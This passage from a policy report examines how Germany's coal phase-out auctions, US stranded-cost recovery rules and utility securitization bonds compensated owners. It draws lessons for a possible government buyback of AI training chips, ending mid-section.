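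Competition was strongest in the second round. The regulator wanted only 1,500 MW, southern plants could now take part, and owners who had lost in the first round could try again. The highest winning bid was 38 percent of the ceiling. No plant with a grid factor won, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* attributes the low bids to the approaching end of compensation, which made owners afraid of losing to a competitor.

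That explanation doesn't fit a bid of zero, which earns nothing. An owner who bid zero probably wanted to close the plant anyway. Winning owners got a fixed closing date and no longer had to notify the authorities of the closure separately.

The third round was the first to attract too few bids. The average payment per megawatt was 55 percent higher than in the first round, even though the ceiling was lower. Some owners received the maximum of €155,000. The regulator still expected to meet its 2022 target, partly because other plants were closing or switching fuels outside the scheme, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

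Prices did not always fall when a round attracted more bids than it needed. The fourth round sought only 433 MW of closures, and Clean Energy Wire's *Germany chooses three more coal plants to go offline by 2023* reports that the three winners included a 510 MW Uniper plant. At least one winner received the ceiling price. A high bid can win such a round if the plant emits a lot or its rivals carry a grid factor.

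Every valid bid won in the fifth round, so the owners could all have asked for €107,000. They asked for €45,000 on average, according to Enerdata, an energy research firm, and gave up about €63 million. They could not know that there would be too few bids to fill the round. Losing had also become riskier, since the regulator could now close a plant without compensation if it had not won. Most of the capacity came from two plants in the southwest, EnBW's in Karlsruhe and one in Mannheim.

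The same threat did not lower the price in the sixth round. Only one valid bid remained, from a 472 MW plant at Zolling in Bavaria. TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022) reports that the plant's owner received the legal maximum, about €46 million.

### The threat of closure without payment

The threat of being ordered to close without compensation gives owners a reason to take part in the auctions, but they have a reason to bid low only if they expect competition. An owner who expects no rivals can avoid the order just as well by bidding the ceiling price. The threat is also weaker for newer plants, because the regulator starts with the oldest. The owner of a plant from 2014 could expect to run it for many more years without ever winning a tender.

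The regulator carried out the threat and ordered three plants with a combined capacity of 1.4 GW to close without compensation, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). One was Volkswagen's 277 MW plant, which was excluded from the sixth round for formal reasons and then ordered to close unpaid, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant*. That round had enough volume left for a valid Volkswagen bid to win at any price up to the ceiling, so the error may have cost the company as much as €27 million.

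The seventh round was 262 MW short, and the next plant on the list was EnBW's Heilbronn 7, with almost 780 MW. The regulator ordered the whole plant to close, although its capacity was nearly three times the shortfall. EnBW would have won with any bid up to the ceiling, for a maximum of €69 million. It may have hoped that other owners would fill the round. It was also building a gas plant at the site and may not have wanted to give up the subsidy for replacing coal.

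Only small plants bid in the seventh round. For several more years they were safe from orders to close without compensation, but this round was their last chance to be paid for closing. Clean Energy Wire's *Low turnout in Germany's final auction for early coal power plant shutdowns* reports that fewer owners took part than the regulator had hoped.

According to a Bundestag paper on the bill, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that the draft treated hard coal disproportionately worse than lignite, and asked for no closures without compensation from 2024. Parliament kept these closures. The law it adopted in 2020 provided for an eighth auction round and regular closure orders from 2031, but the plan had changed by the following year, when Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phase-out under KVBG Act* (2021) listed seven rounds, followed by orders without direct compensation. Instead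 of payment, owners get about 30 months' notice before an order takes effect.

### Moorburg

The most surprising winner of the first round was Moorburg, Vattenfall's coal plant in the port of Hamburg. It cost about €3 billion and opened only in 2015, after years of conflict over its permits and the cooling water it took from the Elbe. Its two 800 MW units made up a third of the winning capacity, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. Both units left the electricity market on 1 January 2021, one month after the regulator announced the results, and shut down permanently that July.

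The regulator does not publish individual bids, but no winner received more than €150,000 per MW. Moorburg's payment was therefore at most €240 million, or 8 percent of the plant's cost. At the average bid, it would have been €106 million. A €3 billion plant depreciated evenly over 40 years would still have a book value of more than €2.5 billion after six years. A formula like Alberta's, based on net book value, could have given Vattenfall many times what it accepted in the auction.

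Vattenfall accepted so little because the money spent on construction was gone whether or not the plant closed. Only Moorburg's future earnings mattered, and in 2020 those looked poor. Vattenfall had already written down the plant's value that summer. Felix Matthes, an economist who had sat on the commission that recommended the coal exit, told the Bundestag that market conditions for coal had changed significantly since then, including the gap between coal and gas prices.

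The ranking rule may also have favoured modern plants. A modern plant emits less CO2 per megawatt-hour than an old one, but it is cheaper to run and usually operates for more hours. A modern plant that runs for 5,000 hours a year at 0.75 tonnes per megawatt-hour emits 3,750 tonnes per MW. An old plant that runs for 2,000 hours at 0.95 tonnes emits 1,900, so the modern plant wins if their bids are equal. The rule makes sense if the aim is to cut emissions quickly, but it can close efficient plants while dirtier ones stay open and run more to replace them.

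### Whether the plants would have closed anyway

A closure auction attracts the owners who have the least to lose by closing. This keeps the price down, which is the auction's main advantage, but it also means the state pays some owners who would have closed anyway. Economists call this main weakness adverse selection. The state cannot tell from a low bid whether a plant would have run for another ten years at a modest profit or its owner had already decided to shut it.

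The index did not solve this problem, because it was based on past emissions instead of the emissions that closure would avoid. Suppose the plant in the earlier example that bid €60,000 would have closed in two years anyway, and the one that bid €40,000 would have run for another 12. The first plant still wins the auction, even though paying it to close avoids only 6,000 tonnes per MW at €10 a tonne, while paying the second would avoid 12,000 tonnes per MW at €3.33 a tonne.

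The auctions barred bids from owners who had given binding notice of closure, but this rule excluded only closures that had already been announced. It may even have encouraged owners to keep quiet about their plans until they had tried to get paid.

Some of the winners almost certainly needed no payment. Owners bid zero in three rounds, and other plants closed or converted outside the scheme without winning anything. But a bid of zero costs the state nothing, and when many owners compete, even those who plan to close have to bid low. Overpayment is worst when owners offer less capacity than the state wants to close, because an owner who is about to close anyway can then bid the maximum price and get it. This makes the third and sixth rounds the most doubtful. Together they cost about €265 million, a third or more of the total.

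Electricity prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, after the first round, which makes it harder to say which plants had no profitable future. A plant that ran for 5,000 hours in a year and earned €50 per megawatt-hour after fuel and carbon costs would have made €250,000 per MW, far more than the highest bid of 2020. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant might have been very profitable by then. An owner who expected better prices could also have mothballed a plant in 2020 instead of scrapping it, but accepting the payment ruled that out. The payment to Vattenfall looks like a windfall if judged by 2020 prices, but the state seems to have got a bargain if 2022 prices are used.

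The auctions contributed to a loss of capacity. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherung der Versorgungssicherheit Strom* (2026), a government bill to secure new capacity, describes Germany's surplus of power plants as practically gone, partly because of the coal exit. That statement doesn't show how much of the decline the auction payments caused, because the coal exit also includes lignite closures and closures ordered without payment.

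### Plants kept in reserve and brought back in 2022

Some plants that won a tender did not shut down. The grid operators checked whether they needed each winning plant, and if they did and the regulator agreed, the plant went into the grid reserve. Plants in the reserve could no longer sell electricity on the market but had to be available in critical situations. These included the 875 MW plant at Heyden, the largest winner of the first round, and the plant at Mehrum, near Hanover, which won in the second.

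When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government temporarily allowed reserve plants to sell electricity again so that Germany could burn less gas. Mehrum returned at the beginning of August and Heyden at the end of the month. The regulator held the sixth tender in the same period. *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis* (Wettengel, 2022) describes how the government continued its long-term plan to close plants while trying to keep others running for longer. High electricity prices probably help explain why only one valid bid remained. At the 2022 ceiling of €98,000 per MW, a plant that ran for 5,000 hours in a year would make more than the state would pay it to close if it earned just €20 per megawatt-hour.

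Moorburg did not return. The grid operators had not needed it for the reserve, and it had been shut for a year.

### A buyback auction for chips

None of the proposals for chip consolidation includes an auction, but the German rules show what one would need. An auction would work best for small clusters. In a tender for 20,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 100,000 could bid the maximum price whenever the smaller owners could not supply all 20,000 themselves.

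If owners bid a price per chip and the lowest bids won, owners would give up their oldest chips first and keep the ones that matter for training advanced models. An Nvidia A100 from 2020, for example, has about a third of an H100's computing capacity and sells for much less. The table compares three invented bids.

| Illustrative bids | A100 | H100 | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 0.33 | 1 | 2.5 |
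| Bid per chip | $6,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Bid per H100-equivalent | $18,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 |
| Assumed remaining life | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Bid per H100-equivalent and year | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

A government with $60 million that ranked bids by price per chip would buy 10,000 A100s, which together have the capacity of about 3,300 H100s. If it ranked them by price per unit of capacity, it would buy 4,000 H100s. Old chips can cost more per unit of capacity because owners also value their memory. An A100 can have about 60 percent of an H100's memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip can run a big model.

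The old A100 would still win under a ranking by capacity if its owner asked for only $3,000, or $9,000 per H100-equivalent. The state would then be paying for hardware that might be scrapped soon, as with coal plants near the end of their lives. Dividing each bid by the chip's remaining life as well would correct for this, and in the table it puts the newest chip first and the A100 last. A government would have to set the lifetimes for each model itself, because owners would exaggerate them.

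Capacity is easier to check than emissions in one respect, because a chip's capacity is known from its model, while a coal plant's index depended on how much its owner had chosen to run it. But an H100 in a large, tightly connected cluster matters more for training than one in a university office. A government could adjust the ranking with something like the grid factor, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount from bids for clusters that inspectors would find hard to monitor in place.

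Bids would also have to cover a whole site, as bids in Germany had to cover a whole plant. Otherwise owners would sell their oldest racks and keep the rest running. The drawback is that accepting a large site could overshoot the auction's target volume by far more than any coal plant did.

The German law also banned new coal plants, so no owner could use the payment to build another one. Without a similar limit on chips outside monitored facilities, a company could sell its old cluster to the government and spend the money on a better one. Traders might also buy used chips abroad to sell to the government. The government could prevent that by accepting only chips that owners had registered before it announced the auction.

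The ceiling would have to fall faster than Germany's, which fell by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, a ceiling of $15,000 per H100 would be $12,000 after a year. If chip prices fell by 30 percent over the same year, a chip that started at $15,000 would be worth $10,500, so its owner could use it for the year and then sell it to the state for more than its market value. Holding several rounds within a few months would give owners less time to do this.

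A government that threatened to close clusters without payment would also need a different order of closure. Germany started with the oldest plants, but starting with the oldest clusters would leave the most powerful until last and give their owners little reason to bid. The government could instead start with the largest unmonitored capacity. In the United States, it would probably have to threaten restrictions on the chips' use, since it could not take them without paying.

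Finally, a government would have to decide what happens to the chips it buys. Germany could bring the Heyden and Mehrum plants back in an emergency because they still existed. A state that stored purchased chips could also bring them back into use, so the other parties to an agreement would have reason to ask for joint seals on the warehouse or for the chips' destruction.

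## Recovering stranded costs in US electricity restructuring

In the 1990s, American regulators were opening electricity markets to competition, which would lower prices and leave many utilities unable to recover what they had spent. The regulators were not ordering any plants to close, but they still had to decide whether to compensate the owners. A stranded cost is the part of a past investment that an owner can no longer recover because the rules or the market changed. Regulators had to estimate these costs before anyone knew what electricity would sell for.

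### Why competition threatened the utilities

Before restructuring, a utility had a monopoly in its area and had to serve everyone there. State regulators set prices that covered its costs and gave it a return on its investment. *Order No. 888* (1996), a rule from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes how utilities built large nuclear and other plants because they expected demand and oil prices to keep rising. Demand fell short and oil became cheap. Inflation, high interest rates and stricter safety rules made the plants far more expensive, but customers still paid for them through regulated prices.

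Then efficient gas turbines let small plants generate cheap electricity, so new companies could undercut the utilities. Cohen (1998) adds in *Electric Utilities*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, that many utilities had expensive contracts to buy power. A 1978 law required utilities to buy from small producers, at prices based on what the utility would otherwise have spent on the same power. Some states calculated those prices by assuming that oil would reach as much as $100 a barrel. Oil averaged less than $15 in 1998, so the small producers gained at customers' expense.

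Estimates of the national loss ranged from $10 billion to $500 billion, though most were between $100 billion and $200 billion. Moody's put it at $136 billion, the consulting firm Resource Data International at $122 billion, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory at $72 billion to $104 billion after tax savings. Some plants would gain from competition, because customers had already paid off the plants' costs and the owners could now charge market prices. Resource Data International estimated in Public Utilities Fortnightly that the loss before subtracting these gains was $202 billion, of which nuclear plants accounted for $86 billion.

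### The formula in Order 888

FERC regulates wholesale electricity. When it opened the transmission lines to competitors in April 1996, a town that had bought all its power from one utility could switch to another. The order let the old supplier charge the town for stranded costs if it could show that it had reasonably expected to keep the town as a customer. For wholesale contracts, this applied only to those signed by 11 July 1994. FERC set the charge with a formula:

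stranded cost obligation = (yearly revenue − yearly market value) × length of obligation

Revenue is what the customer paid on average over the previous three years, minus the cost of transmission. Market value is what the utility can get for the power the customer no longer buys. Length is the number of years the utility could have expected to keep the customer.

Suppose a town pays $10 million a year for power. The utility can resell that power for $7 million a year and expected to serve the town for another five years. The town owes $3 million a year for five years, or $15 million. FERC wanted the result as a present value, which is $12 million at a discount rate of 8 percent.

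The result is very sensitive to the forecast. If the power actually sells for $8 million a year, the utility loses only $10 million before discounting, and the town has paid 50 percent too much because the forecast was 12.5 percent too low. The utility had an obvious reason to forecast a low price, so FERC gave the customer ways to challenge the forecast. If the town had signed an equivalent contract with a new supplier for $7.5 million a year, it could use that price instead and owe $12.5 million. The town could also try to sell the released power itself.

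FERC also capped the yearly charge at the customer's contribution to the utility's fixed costs. If fuel and other variable costs made up $8 million of the town's $10 million, the charge could not exceed $2 million a year, because the utility could save the rest by generating less. The cap partly answers Cohen's objection that the formula also reimbursed utilities for inefficient running costs. Maloney, McCormick and McGowan (1996) made a related complaint in *Stranded Cost Recovery* that an asset's value depends on its cash flow, not its revenue.

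Commenters to FERC disagreed about whether to correct the estimate later. Supporters of these corrections, called true-ups, cited the disastrous oil-based contracts. FERC agreed that true-ups were more accurate in theory but chose a single estimate, because repeated recalculation would prolong uncertainty and disputes. Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues (1998), in *The FERC, Stranded Cost Recovery, and Municipalization*, warned that regulators control at most half of the calculation, since the market determines what a plant will earn. They had worked for a utility in a case under the order, but their warning applies to customers too.

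### California's frozen prices and plant sales

California's 1996 restructuring law went further and opened the retail market. Legislators stated in § 330 of the state's Public Utilities Code that the utilities had held franchise rights and invested in line with state and federal policy. The law let the utilities recover their stranded costs from all existing and future customers in their territories, according to a later summary by the California Legislature (2014). A household could not avoid the charge by changing supplier. The main exceptions were for customers who did not need the utility's wires or had planned their own generators before December 1995.

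Prices for households and small businesses fell by 10 percent on 1 January 1998 and stayed frozen. Bonds financed the cut, and the same customers repaid the bonds through their bills. After covering all its other costs, the utility could put what remained of the frozen price toward its stranded costs.

For example, suppose the frozen price was 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. After 5 cents for delivery and billing and 1 cent for the bonds, 4 cents remained. If the utility bought power on the market for 2.5 cents, it kept 1.5 cents for its stranded costs. If the market price rose to 4 cents, it kept nothing. The monthly charge could therefore be set without forecasting market prices, but the utility would recover its costs quickly only if power stayed cheap.

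California used plant sales to measure its utilities' total losses. Cohen reports that utilities had to sell their fossil-fuel plants, and that the state would set the recoverable total after the auctions. In the simplest case that Basheda and colleagues describe, a plant cost $50 million and can earn $40 million on the market, so the stranded cost is $10 million. An auction replaces the regulator's guess about the $40 million with a buyer's bid. Rhode Island also planned to recalculate its charge of 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour after its utilities auctioned their plants.

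But a sale price can include more than the value of the plant. One company bought an old oil-fired plant in Massachusetts, planning to mothball it and build a gas plant on the site. It was paying largely for the location, whose value a forecast of the old plant's earnings would not have included.

In 2000, wholesale prices in California rose far above what the frozen retail prices could cover. The freeze, which was meant to let the utilities recover their old investments, instead forced them to sell power at a loss. San Diego Gas & Electric had already finished recovering its stranded costs, so the freeze no longer protected its customers. The state later froze their energy rate at 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which the code sections in the California Legislature's *CA SB1195* tied to the end of the freeze at the other two large utilities. The Congressional Budget Office's *Causes and Lessons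 of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) blames parts of the restructuring plan for turning market stress into a crisis.

### Texas checks its forecast

Texas regulators estimated stranded costs with a computer model called ECOM, for "excess cost over market". Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Stranded Costs Projected at -$2.9B to $22B* reports that early results ranged from a $2.9 billion gain for the utilities to $22 billion in stranded costs. The highest figure was based on competition for all customers in 1998, and the lowest on a phase-in lasting until 2006. A report to the state senate in April 1998 still projected stranded costs for nine utilities, with especially large ones for nuclear plants.

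The Texas legislature passed a restructuring law in 1999 and froze prices that September. During the transition, utilities could keep excess earnings to reduce their stranded costs, according to Electricity Forum's *Electricity Fight Powers Up With Billions at Stake*. When regulators updated their stranded-cost model in 2001, it showed that no utility would have any such costs left, according to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2008). The regulators therefore imposed no stranded-cost charge when the market opened in January 2002.

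But the law also required a true-up after 10 January 2004, which would compare the book value of each utility's plants with their market value. Separately, *Tex. Utils. Code Section 39.262* required companies to credit or bill the difference between power prices in actual auctions of generating capacity and the prices the model had assumed.

In the true-up, the parties argued about how to measure market value instead of about forecasts. CenterPoint Energy, the utility in Houston, wanted compensation, while Houston, 30 other cities and large customers argued that the company was owed much less and might owe refunds. CenterPoint said the regulators' 2004 decision forced it to write off $950 million after taxes. The company must therefore have counted on receiving at least that much more than the regulators allowed, although the model had put its stranded costs at zero three years earlier.

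The case was still in the courts at the end of 2007. In 2011, nine years after the market opened, the Texas Supreme Court overturned the regulators' method of valuing the plants, along with several other decisions behind the write-off (*State of Texas v. Public Utility Commission of Texas*). Utilities and regulators had also gone to court over whether interest should run from the opening of the market or from the final order at least two years later. Two years of interest at 8 percent on $1 billion is $166 million.

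If Texas had relied on the highest early estimate, customers could have paid up to $22 billion for losses that the model no longer showed in 2001. If it had stopped at the 2001 estimate, CenterPoint's shareholders would have had to absorb the company's actual losses. With a true-up, customers paid no charge in 2002 and 2003, and later customers had to make up the difference.

### Whether the utilities were entitled to the money

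These methods all assume that someone owes the utilities compensation. In *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, Sidak and Spulber (1996) defended that assumption by treating regulation as a contract in which investors accepted burdens, such as the duty to serve every customer, in exchange for a regulated return. They argued that if the state then let competitors take the customers, it broke the contract and owed compensation under the Constitution's Takings Clause. Williams (1996), in a comment published with the article, summarizes their argument as making exceptions where the state acts to prevent harm or where settling the claims would cost too much. The Clinton administration similarly argued, on grounds of fairness, that regulators had kept utilities from earning unusually high returns and should now protect them from unusually low ones.

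Opponents replied that regulators had promised utilities only a reasonable opportunity to recover their costs. They added that investors had already earned generous returns and had seen competition coming for years. If those returns included a premium for the risk that the rules would change, compensation would pay investors twice for the same risk. In *The Irony of Deregulatory Takings*, Rossi argued that companies are often better able to bear this risk than customers or the government, and favored sharing the cost.

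The U.S. Supreme Court had dealt with part of this question in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967, two Pennsylvania utilities joined a project to build seven nuclear units. The partners cancelled four of them in 1980, after the oil embargo and the Three Mile Island accident had changed the outlook for nuclear power. An investigation found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, so state regulators allowed Duquesne to recover the $35 million it had spent from customers over ten years.

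But at the end of 1982 the legislature had banned charges for plants that were not yet "used and useful in service to the public". The cancelled plants would never meet that standard, so the state's highest court disallowed the payments. The companies argued that this took their property without compensation.

The US Supreme Court disagreed, looking at the total effect of the regulated prices on each company rather than the treatment of a single investment. The cancelled plants made up only 1.9 percent of the investment on which Duquesne earned a return, and losing the payments cut its yearly revenue by 0.4 percent. Duquesne could still earn 16.14 percent on its shareholders' equity. Regulators could have reached the same result by repaying the $35 million and allowing a lower return.

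The Court thought a fair return depended on the risks investors faced, including the risk that a prudent investment would fail. It presumed that Pennsylvania's regulators had allowed a higher return because of this risk, but it did not check. This weakens the claim that investors had already been paid for the risk.

The Court also warned states against arbitrarily switching between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad plants but never got the gains on good ones. Utilities could use this warning against restructuring, since regulators had held down the profits of their good plants for decades. But a permanent move to market prices also lets the owners of cheap plants keep their gains, so it is not clearly the kind of switching the Court warned against. Losses from restructuring could also be much larger than 1.9 percent of a company's investment. Three justices added that courts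 may have to count all prudent investments when judging whether a company's overall return is fair.

The case left states free to refuse some claims, but most states that opened their retail markets let utilities recover all or nearly all of their stranded costs, according to Basheda and colleagues. Political agreement was probably easier to reach with the utilities' support.

### Choosing a method for chips

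For chips, a single forecast would be the quickest of these methods. It would also cover a shorter period, because chips have much shorter lives than power plants. But the market for computing changes faster than the market for electricity, and subtracting one large estimate from another magnifies any error in them. If an owner could earn $5 million a year without a training ban and the government expects $3.5 million with it, the estimated loss over three years is $4.5 million. If demand for permitted work is strong and the chips actually earn $4.5 million a year, the real loss is only $1.5 million.

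Selling the chips would replace one of those estimates with a price, but only for chips under the new rules. In electricity, the other figure in the calculation was a book value that regulators had already reviewed, whereas no regulator has approved the purchase price or depreciation of AI chips. Forced sales could also lower the price if only a few monitored sites were allowed to buy. If an owner sold a whole data center, the price would include the land and the grid connection, much as with the plant in Massachusetts.

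Correcting compensation later would be more practical for chips than it was for power plants, because a year of rental prices covers much of a chip's remaining life. A government could pay most of the estimated loss immediately and recalculate the loss once, after 12 months. To avoid a dispute like CenterPoint's, it would have to specify in advance which prices count, when interest starts and how owners repay any overpayment. The government would still not know what the chips would have earned without the ban, so the recalculation would correct only part of the forecast.

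Chip owners have a much weaker claim than utilities to compensation under a regulatory contract. They have no monopoly territory and no duty to serve everyone, and no state agency approves their purchases or limits their profits. A company that could keep all the gains from a boom in AI cannot easily argue that the public promised to cover its losses. Even if it could, a government would invoke the exception for preventing harm. The company might still have a claim if the state physically took its chips, since that claim would rest on ownership rather than a broken promise. *Duquesne* would not settle such a case, because it concerned the overall return of a regulated monopoly.

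Some owners could have a better argument for compensation. A company might have bought chips to fulfil a government contract, or a state might have promised a licensed data center a certain number of years of operation. FERC's test of reasonable expectation would fit these cases fairly well, since the contract or license would show how long the owner could expect to continue. A government could also offer the sites that survive consolidation a real regulatory bargain, in which it approves their investments and limits their profits. That would make later compensation easier to calculate, but customers or taxpayers would have to cover the cost of chips that became obsolete sooner than the regulator had assumed.

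## Bonds repaid by customers for retired US coal plants

Once regulators have decided how much an owner can recover, customers usually pay it off over many years. Securitization gives the owner the whole sum at once. A company sells bonds to investors, passes the proceeds to the utility, and repays the investors from an unavoidable charge on customers' electricity bills. California used such bonds in the 1990s to finance its price cut, and several states have since used them for coal plants that closed early. One was Rush Island, a plant south of St. Louis that shut down in October 2024 after its owner lost a pollution lawsuit.

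### From a state law to a lump sum

The process starts with a state law because lenders would not be satisfied with an ordinary decision by regulators, who revise electricity prices every few years and can change their minds. Missouri's law, passed in 2021, lets a utility ask the state's Public Service Commission for permission to issue bonds for a plant that has closed or will close early. The commission must find the closure reasonable and prudent, and must expect the bonds to cost customers less, in present value, than the traditional way of recovering the plant's costs.

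If the commission agrees, it issues a financing order that creates a new kind of property, the right to collect a charge from the utility's customers until the bonds are paid off. The order is irrevocable. According to the prospectus for the Rush Island bonds, Ameren Missouri's *$476,121,000 Securitized Utility Tariff Bonds, Series 2024-A* (2024), the commission can't reduce, postpone or end the charge. It can only adjust the charge with a formula to make sure investors are paid.

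The utility then sells this right to a separate company that issues the bonds. Ameren Missouri, the state's largest electricity provider, set up a company that can do almost nothing else. Ameren had to give it cash worth at least 0.5 percent of the bonds, and an independent director must approve any bankruptcy filing by the new company. If Ameren went bankrupt, its creditors could not claim the charge. Investors can therefore ignore Ameren's finances and look only at whether its customers will keep paying. The state does not guarantee the bonds, but they received the highest credit rating.

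All present and future customers in Ameren's territory pay the charge, even if Missouri later lets them choose another supplier. It appears on its own line of the bill as "Rush Island Retirement Cost". People who move away stop paying, and the remaining customers make up the difference.

Regular adjustments, called true-ups, keep the charge high enough to repay the bonds. For the first nine months, Ameren needed to collect $36 million and expected customers to pay for 18.9 billion kilowatt-hours, according to its *Issuance Advice Letter for Securitized Utility Tariff Bonds* (2024). That is 0.19 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1.90 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If sales fell by 10 percent, the charge would rise to 0.21 cents. The commission has 30 days to check each adjustment but can correct only mathematical and clerical errors.

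Investors bought $476.1 million of bonds in December 2024 at an interest rate of 4.85 percent. Ameren received $465.7 million after fees. It still bills customers and collects the charge, and its *Semi-Annual Servicer's Certificate* (2026) describes passing on the estimated receipts within two business days.

### What the lower interest rate saves

Without bonds, a utility might recover its investment in yearly installments that include a return for its shareholders and lenders. Shareholders expect more than buyers of a very safe bond, so the installments are higher. For a debt repaid in equal yearly amounts:

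yearly payment = amount × interest rate ÷ (1 − (1 + interest rate)^−years)

The table applies this to an invented plant with $500 million left to recover over 15 years.

| Method | Yearly payment, millions of dollars | Total over 15 years, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional recovery with a 9 percent return | 62 | 930 |
| Half traditional recovery, half bonds | 55 | 827 |
| Bonds at 5 percent | 48 | 723 |
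| Traditional recovery with no return | 33 | 500 |

Bonds save customers about $14 million a year compared with a 9 percent return, because customers take on a risk that investors would otherwise charge for. Shareholders in an ordinary utility face the risk that regulators will cut its prices or that its customers will leave, but bondholders do not. The saving disappears if the regulator would have refused to allow any return on a closed plant, which was the main argument over Rush Island.

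### Why Rush Island closed

Rush Island's two units started up in 1976 and 1977, and Ameren planned to run them until 2039. It replaced major boiler parts in 2007 and 2010, at a cost of $34 million and $38 million, so that the units would break down less often. They then ran for more hours and emitted more sulfur dioxide. Ameren did not get the permit or install the modern pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires for changes like these.

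The federal government sued Ameren in January 2011. A district court found in 2017 that the company had broken the law and ordered it in 2019 to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. An appeals court upheld the order for Rush Island in 2021. Ameren then asked to close the plant instead, and the judge agreed on the condition that the boilers stop by 15 October 2024.

The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Report and Order* (2024) describes how Ameren compared adding scrubbers to the plant with closing it. Scrubbers would have cost between $681 million and $941 million. Closing was cheaper in 45 of the 48 combinations of assumptions that Ameren tested, and the middle estimate was that it would save customers $1.45 billion. That figure depends partly on the carbon prices Ameren expected, but the commission found nothing to suggest that adding scrubbers to a plant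 almost 50 years old would have been the better choice, and it ruled that closing was prudent.

The commission allowed $461.4 million of the $512.8 million that Ameren requested. The bonds were larger than the allowed amount because they also covered fees and the cost of financing the plant between its closure and the bond sale. Most of the money was for the plant's remaining book value. Customers will also pay $9 million for old engineering studies of scrubbers that Ameren never built, because the company had used the studies to estimate the cost of keeping the plant open.

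The commission refused a request for $3.7 million to help the local school district and community replace lost tax revenue, calling it a charitable contribution. It also excluded software and office furniture, because customers would have paid interest for 15 years on things with much shorter remaining lives.

### The consumer advocate's objection

The Office of the Public Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, opposed the bonds. In its *Initial Brief* (2024), it argued that Ameren was closing the plant only because it had lost the pollution case. The judge in that case had found that Ameren knew or should have known it needed permits, and that its decisions caused more than 162,000 tons of excess sulfur dioxide. The office concluded that regulators could not assess the closure without assessing the decisions that led to it.

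At a hearing, the judge complained that Ameren was still telling regulators it had acted reasonably, although he had found that it hadn't. In March 2024, he ordered the company to send the commission a transcript of that hearing.

The commission replied that the law required it to judge only the decision to close the plant. Even if the earlier decisions were imprudent, nobody could yet say how much they had cost customers, so it left that question to future cases. The commission's reading of the statute is fair, but it meant Ameren got its money before regulators had decided whether it deserved all of it.

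The advocate also disputed the estimate of what customers would have paid without the bonds. In Missouri, a utility normally earns a return only on property that serves customers, so a closed plant no longer qualifies. The advocate therefore wanted to compare the bonds with 15 years of payments that included no return for the utility. Its own witness pointed out that bonds can never be cheaper by that measure.

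The commission answered that this reading would make the law useless. Legislators had asked for a comparison with the traditional method of "financing and recovery", and financing has a cost. For that cost, the commission used 6.82 percent, the average return that Ameren's investors were allowed to earn on its other property. On a similar basis, Ameren had estimated that customers would save $75.8 million in present value.

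But the commission also acknowledged that it had never allowed a return in the few cases where it had given early-closing plants special treatment. The official saving therefore compares the bonds with something the commission had not done before. Recovering $461.4 million over 15 years without a return would cost customers $30.8 million a year. The bonds cost about $45.4 million a year, before taxes and running fees, so customers pay roughly $220 million more in total than under the advocate's method. The commission's answer works as an interpretation of the law, but it doesn't show that customers saved money.

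### San Juan and North Carolina

New Mexico's bonds covered workers and communities as well as the owner. In 2020, regulators approved up to $361 million of bonds for the last two units of the San Juan coal plant, which belonged mostly to Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM). About $20 million was for severance and job training, and another $20 million was for state funds to help displaced workers, tribal communities and the local economy. Missouri refused a much smaller request partly because its law, unlike New Mexico's, did not mention community costs.

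That law, the Energy Transition Act of 2019, also let PNM recover all of its remaining investment in the units it was retiring. When two other units at San Juan closed in 2017, shareholders had to absorb half.

The plant closed in September 2022, but PNM did not sell the bonds until November 2023. Until then, customers kept paying for the closed plant through their ordinary rates, which included a return for PNM. Regulators had ordered the company to give customers credits as soon as the units closed, but PNM appealed. It eventually agreed to credit customers $115 million over a year. Ameren sold its bonds about two months after Rush Island closed, so the problem was much smaller there.

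North Carolina's 2021 energy law allowed utilities to use bonds for only half of the book value of certain coal plants that closed early. Customers would still pay for the other half through ordinary rates, including a return to shareholders, so the limit did not make shareholders share the loss. It also gave customers only half of the possible saving. In the $500 million example, they would pay $55 million a year, compared with $48 million if bonds covered the full book value.

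### How widely utilities have used the bonds

By 2026, utilities had sold such bonds for at least ten coal plants in Michigan, Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico and Missouri. Michigan accounts for about half of them. Some of the bonds also covered other costs, such as fuel and power that Liberty, the owner of the Asbury plant in Missouri, had bought during a winter storm. Liberty went to court because regulators had approved less than it requested, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals (2023).

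Ten plants is few compared with the hundreds of coal units that American utilities have closed since 2010. Many of these units were so old that little of the investment was left to recover. Bonds also have fixed legal and banking costs, which came to $10.4 million for Rush Island, so they make little sense for small amounts.

Federal policy has since made closing dates less certain. In May 2025, the US Department of Energy used emergency powers to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open just before it was due to close. In December it issued similar orders, which ran into 2026, for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Each order lasts up to 90 days, but the department can renew it.

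Rush Island had already closed by then. If a utility sold bonds for a plant and the government then kept it open, investors would still get their money, because the charge doesn't depend on whether the plant runs. But customers could pay for both the closure and part of the cost of keeping the plant open, and they might never get the savings that regulators had calculated. States could avoid this by letting utilities sell the bonds only after a plant has shut down, although the utility would then have to finance the plant for longer.

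### Whether owners lose enough

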